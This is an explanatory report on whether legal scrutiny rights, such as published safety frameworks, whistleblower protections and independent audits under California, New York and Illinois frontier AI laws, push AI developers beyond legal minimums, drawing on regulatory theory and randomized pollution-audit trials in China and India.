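# Whether third-party scrutiny rights lead AI developers to adopt voluntary safety practices beyond legal requirements

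## What scrutiny rights exist and what counts as going beyond the law

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They make many safety decisions themselves, including which harmful abilities to test for before release, how to protect a model from theft, and when to hold a product back. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that let outsiders see some of this work, and Illinois will require the largest developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. These laws are meant to make it harder for companies to break their word or the law. A company that expects outsiders to read its safety documents may also start taking precautions that no law requires, and its competitors may copy them. It is not yet clear whether this happens in AI.

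The new statutes leave much to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the law as a bargain. The state trusts developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies gain some power to verify the companies' claims. Such a law doesn't define how safe a model must be, so a good deal depends on what developers choose to do beyond the legal minimum.

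### Who may do what

A *scrutiny right* is a legal entitlement that lets a party other than the developer or the regulator inspect, test, obtain information about or challenge the developer's practices. The definition excludes a regulator's own inspections and any access that a company grants voluntarily and can withdraw. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses a broader term, "third-party assessment", for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. The narrower term is more useful here because a company that can end the scrutiny whenever it likes has less reason to change its practices.

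The most common legal tool is public disclosure, which gives everyone the same information. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to issue a transparency report with each new frontier model. Readers have no right to ask follow-up questions. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

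Researcher access rights let qualified researchers, but not the general public, request data that a company has not published. The European Union's Digital Services Act grants this right for large online platforms, but SB 315 has no equivalent for AI models.

It also does not protect uninvited testing. A researcher who probes a model for flaws without permission may breach the company's terms of use and risk a lawsuit. A *safe harbour* is a rule or promise that removes this threat for testing done in good faith. Illinois legislators did make invited testing a little easier. Giving an outsider a model mainly for research or evaluation does not count as "deploying" it, so a developer can do this before release without triggering the transparency report requirement.

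Whistleblower channels rely on employees, who are not quite outsiders. But the law treats employees and the company as separate persons, and employees often know things that outsiders would not think to ask about. SB 315 bars developers from gagging or punishing "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Covered employees are the staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The act protects reports to public authorities and certain people within the company, but not to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it a monthly update.

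Standing to sue would be the strongest tool, because a court can compel a company to produce documents and change its conduct. State legislators have withheld it from the public, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the frontier law in all three states. Illinois residents may report a critical safety incident to the state, but officials can choose whether to review the public's reports, while they are required to review those from developers.

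### Why an audit duty gives outsiders less

An *audit duty* obliges a developer to have an independent body check it. This body works as the developer's contractor, so an audit duty is not a scrutiny right, though people easily confuse the two because both let an outsider inspect the developer.

Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer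 must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy.

Only that last step gives the public any right, and it is a right to the developer's edited copy of the results. A citizen or a rival company cannot choose the auditor, question it, or sue if the audit never takes place. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from the state's freedom of information law.

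The audit standard is also lenient. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that requires a developer to write a framework on ten listed topics, follow it, and publish the required reports. A company that wrote a modest framework and followed it should pass.

Audits could still be more effective than public disclosure. An auditor with the unredacted files may find problems that no reader of a public summary could, and a company may behave better because it knows this. But because the two mechanisms differ, we can infer little about audits whose results stay mostly private from evidence that public disclosure changed firms' conduct.

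### What AI law provides in December 2026

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes common definitions, thresholds and structure across the California, New York and Illinois laws. DLA Piper (2026) also finds their scope and substance very similar, apart from the Illinois audit provisions. Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes the heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its audit duty has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

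| Law or text | Status and dates | What outsiders can see or do | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Read safety frameworks and transparency reports | No audit duty |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No audit duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Read frameworks, transparency reports and redacted audit reports; report incidents to the state | Annual audit of large developers; penalties up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million |
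| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; auditor registry due in 2027; registration compulsory for auditors from 1 January 2029 | Consult published information about auditors | No duty on developers; voluntary audits by registered or state-credentialed bodies |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; developers choose whether to sign | No right of entry for outsiders | Signatories commit to external evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
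| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; not law | Would let the public read redacted audit and assessment reports | Would require annual audits of large developers and continuing assessment of very large ones |

California's two September laws regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells a covered AI audit to register with the state and forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work. SB 813 adds an optional higher tier, the *independent verification organisation*, an outside body with a government credential to assess AI developers or systems. A developer has one self-interested reason to hire such a body. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat the audit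 as a mitigating factor, though it calls the phrase unclear. An audit bought for this reason still counts as going beyond the law, because the definition depends only on whether the law requires the audit.

More scrutiny rights may follow. On 18 September California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to recommend by 16 November whether verifiers should work on site at frontier companies. Virginia legislators have directed a state commission to study the licensing of auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

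Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it meets binding duties under the EU's AI Act. In the version published in July 2025, signatories commit to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. This complicates any claim about American law, because developers generally sell the same model in the US and Europe. An outside evaluation that looks voluntary in California may be the company's way of complying with EU law.

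The pending federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go furthest. Its audit clause closely follows the Illinois wording, but it adds requirements for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to retain a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department and the company simultaneously at least every six months, so the company could not withhold a bad result. Federal and participating state officials, but not members of the public, could contest a redaction as overbroad.

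OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent assessment but not the whole bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported. The bill's prospects are uncertain. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). On 19 November Trahan, a co-sponsor, released a revised summary under which more protective state laws would survive, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full new text was still unreleased. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

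### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose a developer with revenue well above $500 million hires an independent auditor in December 2026 to check whether it follows its safety framework. The audit would be voluntary in the narrow sense that no American frontier law requires one on that date and SB 315 is not yet in force, and the company might present it as leadership in a press release. But the company must hire an auditor from 1 January 2028 anyway, and it has practical reasons to start early. It can find its weak spots before the results become public, and good auditors may be scarce once every large developer needs one.

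This is *anticipatory adoption*, taking up a measure before the date on which an enacted or expected law requires it. If the company had hired the same auditor for the same job in January 2028, that would have been *compliance*. A *beyond-compliance practice* is a safety measure that no law in force at the time requires of the developer and no coming law is about to require. The second condition excludes anticipatory adoption. The December audit would qualify if the company did something the 2028 duty doesn't require, such as including models below the computing threshold or publishing the auditor's report without redactions.

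Voluntary practices are harder to distinguish from legal compliance when a law has been proposed but not passed. If the company asked its auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate, it would exceed the Illinois duty but match what the FRONTIER Act would require of very large developers. Whether the company is volunteering or preparing to comply depends partly on how likely its managers think the bill is to pass. Outsiders cannot observe that, though they can observe what the company does if the bill fails.

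Statutes occasionally specify which practices are voluntary. Illinois developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice and to report safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. A developer that did either would clearly be going beyond the law.

Under SB 315, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces the same penalties as one that skips its audit. Once the framework duty takes effect, a voluntary precaution therefore becomes enforceable when the company writes it into the framework. The company can amend the framework, but must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. This could make good practices last, but it could equally lead lawyers to keep the framework minimal and leave out more ambitious measures.

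Two other kinds of conduct can be mistaken for beyond-compliance practice. The first is keeping a *margin of safety*. A developer that must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours may give its staff a 48-hour deadline so that an ordinary delay does not put it in breach. A company that cared only about avoiding penalties would do the same. The second is *symbolic compliance*, which means adopting policies or creating offices that appear to meet a requirement without changing what the company does. The Illinois auditor must examine both the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for safety. Empowerment matters because a company can easily appoint a head of safety who has no power to delay a launch.

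### From a legal right to a changed norm

Before a scrutiny right can lead a company to go beyond legal requirements, it must first exist in law, and somebody must use it. Published frameworks change little if nobody with technical knowledge reads them, and an incident hotline has no effect until someone calls. The outsider using the right must learn, or plausibly be able to learn, something the company would rather keep quiet. That information must then reach people whose reaction the company cares about, such as customers, investors, staff or legislators.

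Whether scrutiny improves safety practices then depends on how the examined firm responds. It may fix the problem and go further. It may also do only what is on the auditor's checklist, or write vaguer documents the next time.

For one firm's generous response to become a norm, the practice must spread to developers whom nobody examined or named, an effect known as *spillover*. Spillover is hard to identify in the AI industry because the laws cover every large developer at once, so there may be few unexamined firms of similar size for comparison. Companies that adopt the same measure in the same month may also be either copying each other or responding to the same bill.

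Finally, the practice has to persist after attention moves elsewhere, even when keeping it costs money or delays a release. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, and California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so evidence on the later steps has to come mostly from older laws and other industries, where researchers have had decades to see which changes lasted.

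## Theories of why scrutiny could raise or lower voluntary effort

Economists and sociologists have proposed several reasons why a firm under outside scrutiny might do more than the law requires, and a few why it might do less. These reasons lead to different predictions about how long the extra effort lasts and whether other firms copy it. Once the inspectors leave, for example, a company that only wanted to avoid an accidental breach will behave differently from one whose engineers have come to think the old practice was careless.

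### Keeping clear of a limit

In the simplest mechanism, companies exceed legal requirements to reduce the risk of accidental violations, without any change of attitude. For example, a factory's permit might cap a pollutant at 100 units a day, while its daily emissions are normally distributed around the managers' target with a standard deviation of 10. If the managers aimed for exactly 100, the factory would break the limit on half of all days. To keep the chance of a breach on any day to 2.5%, they must aim for 80.4, which is 1.96 standard deviations below the limit. To keep it to 0.1%, they must aim for 69.1, which is 3.09 standard deviations below.

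If the neighbours can see the daily readings and sue over each breach, breaches become more expensive, and the managers move from the first target to the second. Average emissions fall by 14%, leaving the factory's pollution 31% below what its permit allows. The managers may be acting only to avoid lawsuits, even though the result looks like environmental leadership.

This mechanism requires a measurable limit and some variation that the firm cannot control. The margin should shrink when control improves. If new equipment halves the standard deviation, the cautious factory can aim at about 84.5 with the same 0.1% risk, and its pollution rises even though nobody has become less careful. The mechanism also gives the firm no reason to reduce pollutants that have no limit. The American frontier AI laws set few numerical limits on conduct apart from reporting deadlines, so margins of safety probably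 explain little of what developers do.

### Pressure from people the firm needs

Reputation can motivate precautions where the law does not require them. A firm depends on customers, staff and investors. If these people learn through scrutiny how the firm behaves, and prefer a safer one, extra precautions can recover their cost, provided that these people understand the information and can switch to another firm. If this theory is right, firms will concentrate their effort on what outsiders can see, and well-known firms will make more effort.

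Innes and Sam (2008) list several self-interested motives that economists have suggested for voluntary pollution cuts, including avoiding boycotts and future liability, prompting tighter standards that raise rivals' costs, and earning fewer inspections. The last motive should weaken as scrutiny passes from regulators to outsiders, because a regulator can offer fewer inspections in exchange for voluntary effort, but no single official can give up a right that belongs to the public.

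Sociologists add that a law can change what people regard as fair, even in matters it does not regulate. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, studied personnel practices at 52 American organisations during and after the civil rights legislation of the 1960s. None of those laws required employers to let non-union staff appeal against managers' decisions, yet a growing number of employers set up formal procedures for such appeals. In Edelman's explanation, the laws opened employers' conduct to public scrutiny and gave employees and the public new grounds for criticism, so employers who managed arbitrarily began to lose legitimacy. Larger organisations, those closer to the public sphere and those with a separate personnel department faced more of this pressure, which explained differences in how quickly organisations adopted the procedures.

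Edelman's theory comes closest of these to the idea that scrutiny changes norms. But the civil rights movement was reshaping opinion at the same time, and Edelman treats the movement and the laws as one source of pressure, so the study cannot isolate the laws' effect. Edelman also concedes that separating employers' search for legitimacy from their interest in efficiency or in controlling workers would be very difficult.

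### Volunteering to keep a stricter law away

Firms may also adopt voluntary measures to prevent legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who must spend resources to enter politics. In this model, firms can deter them through voluntary restraint, which improves consumers' position enough that a political campaign is no longer worthwhile.

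As a simplified example, suppose a law would cut pollution by 50 units, each unit cut is worth $1 million to the public, and a campaign to pass the law would cost $20 million. If firms voluntarily cut slightly more than 30 units, the law would add less than $20 million in benefits, so the public would have no reason to campaign for it. The firms would avoid the cost of cutting the remaining units.

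Scrutiny rights affect the cost of the campaign. If published data reduce that cost to $5 million, the firms must volunteer slightly more than 45 units. If campaigning were free, the firms would have to match the law in full, so forestalling it would save them nothing.

Maxwell and colleagues found that firms reduced toxic releases when the threat of regulation rose. The researchers measured that threat by the growth of conservation group membership, which is an imperfect measure because members are also customers and neighbours, and firms may have been responding to them as such.

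Unlike anticipatory adoption, this strategy leads a firm to offer somewhat less than the law would require. The firm's effort should increase as the bill becomes more likely to pass and decrease if the bill fails. Firms may also free ride, since every firm benefits if the bill fails, whether or not it contributed.

### Giving outsiders some of the regulator's powers

A firm may go beyond the rules as its side of a bargain with the regulator. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) starts from a pollution game that the political scientist John Scholz devised. In each round, the firm either works towards the law's purpose or evades it, and the agency either overlooks technical violations or enforces every rule.

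| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works towards the law's purpose | 100 tons of sulphur removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

Beyond-compliance effort happens in the top left cell, where the agency tolerates minor breaches and the firm in return reduces harm in ways the rules do not require. But in a single round, each side gains by abandoning the bargain whatever the other does, so both end up in the bottom right cell, which is worse for both. If the game repeats, the agency can give the firm a reason to cooperate by being flexible until the firm evades, then strict until it stops evading. A firm that starts evading saves $1 million at once and then pays an extra $1 million in every later round. It does better to cooperate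 if it values money in the next round more than half as much as money now.

But a long relationship also gives the firm time to win the regulator over. Ayres and Braithwaite model this "capture" as the weight an agency puts on the firm's interests. If $1 million counts for as much as 25 tons of sulphur, an agency that gives more than a third of its weight to the firm prefers tolerating evasion to punishing it. The firm can then stop its extra effort and cheat safely. In their account, capture is not always harmful, because a regulator who cares somewhat about a firm's costs may stop making pointless demands on a firm that is already cooperating.

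Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is *tripartism*, which makes a public interest group a third party to regulation. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and has the same standing to sue or prosecute as the regulator. To cheat safely, the firm must now capture the agency and every group with these powers. If there are five groups, each as expensive to win over as the agency, capture costs six times as much for the same gain. Firms can corrupt public interest groups too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the position to be contestable, with rival groups and leaders free to displace anyone who is corrupted.

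A group could instead be too hostile. If it sues a firm that is cooperating, the firm's costs rise from $2 million to $4 million and the bargain collapses. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge this risk but argue that excluding groups makes them combative. A group that cannot tell whether a firm is cooperating does better to fight in either case, and leaders who cannot deliver real results offer their members symbolic victories. Scholz's study of 34 American states found that workplace safety enforcement worked less well where workers filed more complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that poor enforcement may have caused the complaints, and that a right to complain is much weaker than a right to take part in negotiations.

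*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that the book does not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical. They also say that legal rights will not be enough for a group without money or technical advisers, which seems especially relevant to AI. American frontier laws grant the public none of the three powers in full, so we will learn little about tripartism from the record under those laws.

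### How one firm's practice spreads

Spillover can work like a chain reaction. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices that depend on how many other people have already made them. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The main example is a crowd that might riot, but the model also covers strikes and the spread of innovations.

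Suppose seven AI developers will each let outsiders test their models before release once a certain number of the others have done so, and that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The developer at 0 adopts the practice first, which is enough for the one at 1, then for the one at 2, and eventually all seven adopt. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 3 to 3.14, but adoption would stop after the first developer because no other would move after only one predecessor.

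In this second group, scrutiny of a single company could have a very large effect. If exposure pushes any one of the six holdouts to adopt, two developers will have adopted, so every remaining developer with a threshold of 2 follows, and then the rest do too. If the thresholds were instead 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, the same push would add only that one developer. The same law could therefore produce a large spillover in one industry and none in another.

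In Granovetter's model, *r(t+1) = F(r(t))*, where *F(x)* is the share of the group with thresholds at or below *x* and *r(t)* is the share that has acted by time *t*. The process stops when *F(r) = r*. In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100. Ties between people also matter. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 people out of 100 rioting will stay out, but may join if many of the 48 are friends whose example counts double. Developers may similarly give more weight to a close competitor than to a distant one.

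The basic model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing, but companies often cannot see each other's internal precautions. A disclosure law could therefore start a cascade of adoption by making existing practice visible. It could also prevent one by revealing that fewer rivals take a precaution than people had thought.

Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from what a group ends up doing. The developer with a threshold of 6 may think outside testing is a waste of money and adopt it only to avoid being the last one without it. Researchers also cannot observe thresholds directly, so unless they estimate them in advance, they can make the model fit almost any outcome.

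### When the threat of exposure produces silence

Scrutiny could also make firms less open. Activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave BP a mock award for "greenwash" but focused less on Exxon, for years one of the loudest corporate sceptics about climate change. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) modelled this pattern in *Greenwash*, where they define greenwash as publishing good news about a firm's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad.

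The firm in their model has two activities. Each succeeds with probability *r*, adding *u* to the firm's value, or fails, adding a smaller amount *d*. The managers learn each result with probability *θ*. They can keep a result secret but cannot lie about it, and investors know that managers who don't report a result may not know it or may be hiding bad news. If the firm reports one success and nothing about its other activity, an activist investigates. A firm that was hiding a failure then suffers a penalty *P* with probability *α*. The ratio *η = αP/(u − d)* is the expected penalty divided by the most that the firm could gain from greenwash.

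The penalty matters only to a firm that knows it has one success and one failure. If *η* is zero, the firm always reports the success alone. If *η* is 1 or more, it reports both results when *r* is below 1/(2 − *θ*) and neither when *r* is above it.

Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and managers learn half of their results. The dividing line is then an *r* of two thirds. Consider a firm with an 80% success rate. If it reports both results, investors value its two activities at 1. If it says nothing, they value them at about 1.27, because they think the managers probably don't know the results yet and they expect those results to be good, so the firm stays silent. If the success rate is 50%, investors would value a silent firm's activities at only about 0.67, so the firm reports everything. The threat of exposure therefore leads firms that people already distrust to disclose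 their results, but leads firms with a good reputation and incomplete information to stay silent.

In this model, firms that know more about their own impacts disclose more. As *θ* approaches 1, investors read silence as an admission of bad news, and firms with mixed results return to full disclosure. This gives managers a reason not to find out, because an internal system for tracking environmental impacts would remove the firm's excuse of ignorance, and the model includes no offsetting benefit. Lyon and Maxwell cite research by Magali Delmas in which many American firms declined to adopt ISO 14001, a standard for such systems, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. An AI developer might likewise be tempted to skip a test whose result it would have to publish. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that governments may need to push firms to measure their own impacts.

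The model covers only disclosure and holds the success rate fixed, so we cannot conclude that firms that go silent also become more dangerous. The activist in the model punishes selective reporting but never silence, whereas a disclosure law can punish silence on the topics it lists. Under such a law, the main risk is that firms stop volunteering information on other topics.

### Doing what the law says and no more

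A legal minimum can become the norm. Scholz's pollution game shows one way this can happen. Suppose a firm develops a cleaner production process, and an inspector then insists that it also install the scrubber that the rules specify. The firm pays $4 million instead of the $2 million it expected, so next time it will install only the scrubber. A law can also make extra effort less useful as advertising, since every competitor can now tell customers that it meets the official standard. If either effect crowds out extra effort, firms should cluster at the minimum, including some that used to exceed it.

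Lyon and Maxwell quote a 2003 activist report on Royal Caribbean, a cruise company that promoted its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only three of its 26 ships. All three sailed in Alaska, where state law set the industry's strictest standards. The case shows that a company can own a safer technology and know how to run it, yet use it only where the law is strict. It doesn't prove crowding out, because nobody knows whether the company would have equipped more ships without the Alaskan law.

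Edelman's theory also explains symbolic compliance. Firms have to comply with a new law, or at least appear to, while limiting the disruption to their work. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises a 1992 article by Edelman, describes three features of law that encourage symbolic responses: ambiguous wording, a focus on procedure and weak enforcement. The Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers largely worked out for themselves what compliance meant. Laws that require a written safety framework without specifying how safe a model must be have at least the first two features.

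The grievance procedures that support Edelman's account of legitimacy may also be partly symbolic. The 1990 study counted any written procedure with more than one level of appeal, and such a count cannot show whether employees got fairer decisions. Non-union procedures were less likely than union ones to let employees bring counsel or take a final appeal to an impartial outsider.

*When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) treats selective disclosure as another symbolic strategy, since it gives an impression of transparency while hiding how the firm performs. Symbolic measures may still have consequences. For example, an employee can invoke a written right of appeal that the employer never expected anyone to use.

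### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms can operate in one company at once, and managers asked about their motives will tend to name the one that makes them look best. A firm's behavior when circumstances change is better evidence of its motives than its managers' answers.

The failure of a bill can help show why firms adopted voluntary practices. Firms that adopted them to stop the bill should relax soon afterwards, while firms worried about their customers should continue for as long as the customers are watching. A technical improvement that makes accidents rarer would help identify firms that exceed the requirements only as a margin of safety against breaches, because they will use the improvement to move closer to the legal limit.

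The order in which firms act can help distinguish copying from a shared reaction to the same bill. Copying should take longer than a shared reaction and spread between competitors or between firms that staff move between. To show spillover, a researcher therefore needs to know when unexamined firms learned what others were doing.

To detect symbolic compliance, researchers need to examine a firm's decisions. They can ask how often employees win their appeals, or whether a head of safety has ever delayed a product. The number of published documents is a poor measure, because a firm can publish more without changing its conduct, and in Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm with good results might publish less.

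A changed norm would be easiest to recognise if a firm kept a costly precaution that outsiders could not see, after scrutiny had ended and when no stricter law was expected. Fear of penalties, concern for reputation and the wish to avoid stricter laws would not explain this.

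## Experiments that assigned outside scrutiny at random

Companies that attract outside scrutiny usually differ from those that don't. They may be larger, pollute more or already be in political trouble, so comparing the two groups cannot show what the scrutiny itself did. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which companies outsiders examine. They have done so in trials of pollution control in China and India, where many factories break the legal limits. These trials mostly measure compliance with existing rules, but a few results bear on whether scrutiny can lead companies to go beyond those rules.

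### Public and private complaints

China requires its major polluters to run automatic monitors and publishes the hourly readings alongside the legal limits, so anyone can spot a breach. By January 2020 the system covered 24,620 plants. About a third of them had broken a limit in 2019, even though the data were public.

In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when citizens use the data to complain. From May to December 2020, they checked for new breaches every day. They took no action against a control group of about one seventh of the firms. When a firm in another seventh broke a limit, a volunteer posted the violation on Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local environmental regulator. For the remaining five sevenths, volunteers made much the same complaint privately, by contacting the regulator, phoning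 the firm, or both. They filed 2,941 complaints in all.

On an average day, 0.94% of control firms broke a limit. Assigning firms to public complaints cut this rate by 62%, compared with 24% for private complaints. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in firms' emissions by 12.2% and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7%. The effects of private complaints on emissions were much smaller and not statistically significant. Phoning the firm worked about as well as complaining privately to the regulator.

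Publicity seems to have worked largely through the regulators. Buntaine and colleagues hired a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. This made regulators about 40% more likely to reply, from a base of 15.5%, and about 65% more likely to document an on-site inspection. Their replies were twice as long. Regulators had told the researchers that local politicians wanted economic growth, but a protest over pollution could end an official's career. The researchers conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' priorities from growth towards preventing unrest.

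The results gave less support to the idea that firms were protecting their reputation with customers. Firms that make finished goods might care more about their public image, but they did not consistently respond more than other firms.

The control firms' readings were as public as the other firms', so the trial measures the effect of using a scrutiny right. The violations in 2019 suggest that publishing the data had not been enough by itself.

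### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to have an independent audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The order required plants to be audited but gave the public no right to see the results.

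Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of all 473 plants subject to this type of audit in two industrial regions, they randomly chose 233 for the new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

| | Old system | New system | Purpose of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
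| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned auditors at random | Plants could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year | Auditors could afford proper tests, and their income did not depend on pleasing the plant |
| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings without warning | Auditors who invented readings risked discovery |
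| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | Honest work paid better |

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* puts the average cost of a full audit at 40,000 rupees. The old price was too low to cover that cost, which suggests that many auditors skipped some of the tests.

The researchers also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the true figure was 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement.

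Once the reports became more accurate, the plants' average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point, which suggests that auditors became more candid, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomise when the bonus started.

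Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody rechecked their audits, and a reputation for leniency would still help them win work if they were not assigned at random. An auditor who wants to be rehired has an incentive to be lenient even where the fee cannot depend on the findings, as under the Illinois law for AI developers.

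### Obeying the limit or going further

In China, firms facing public complaints spent more days below 40% of the legal limit, rather than clustering just under it. This looks at first like beyond-compliance practice, because a firm would not normally need to go nearly that far below the limit for a margin of safety.

But the researchers had visited plants with inspectors and found that almost all the large polluters already owned the equipment they needed to comply, though some switched it off at times to save energy. When the equipment runs properly, emissions at most firms can fall well below the limit, so a firm that only wanted to comply would produce the same readings. The improvement also came from firms that had broken a limit in the seven weeks before the trial. Buntaine and colleagues found little evidence of any effect among firms with no recent violations, whose extra effort would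 more clearly have been voluntary.

In Gujarat, many plants reduced their pollution without reaching the limit. About 57% of readings at the control plants complied, and the new audit rules raised this share by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The limit for biochemical oxygen demand, another measure of water pollution, was 30 milligrams per litre, but readings averaged 191 at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, so an average plant in this group could improve by that much and still be at more than four times the limit.

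The regulator's penalties help explain this. It warned plants of closure or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the legal limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most, seemingly to avoid the harshest penalties. There is no sign that they had come to see even the legal limit as normal.

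A trial with Chinese city governments used a scale on which cities earn points for exceeding the law. Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, worked with the Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese non-governmental organisation (NGO) that rates cities from 0 to 100 on how well they publish information about pollution. A city that fully obeys the national disclosure rules scores 60 and can earn the other 40 points by making the information timely, convenient and easy to understand.

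The researchers scored 50 cities that had not been rated before. The institute published the scores of 25 of them, which the researchers had chosen at random, and kept the rest secret. Both groups averaged about 40 at the start. Two years later, the cities with published scores averaged 53.4 and the others 46.3. Publication added about 7 points, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

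Even the cities with published ratings scored below 60 on average. Some may have exceeded the law on particular topics while breaking it on others, but an average wouldn't show this. The effect may also be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose cities they expected to respond well.

### Whether others followed and whether it lasted

Complaints about some firms could have led to more violations at others if regulators had moved inspectors away from them. To test this, Buntaine and colleagues assigned 95% of firms to receive complaints in some cities and 70% in others. Control firms broke the limits about equally often in both groups of cities, so there was no sign that complaints about other firms led them to violate more. Firms assigned to complaints committed about 20% fewer violations in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities, and ambient sulphur dioxide levels were about 3.5%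 lower, but both results were only marginally significant.

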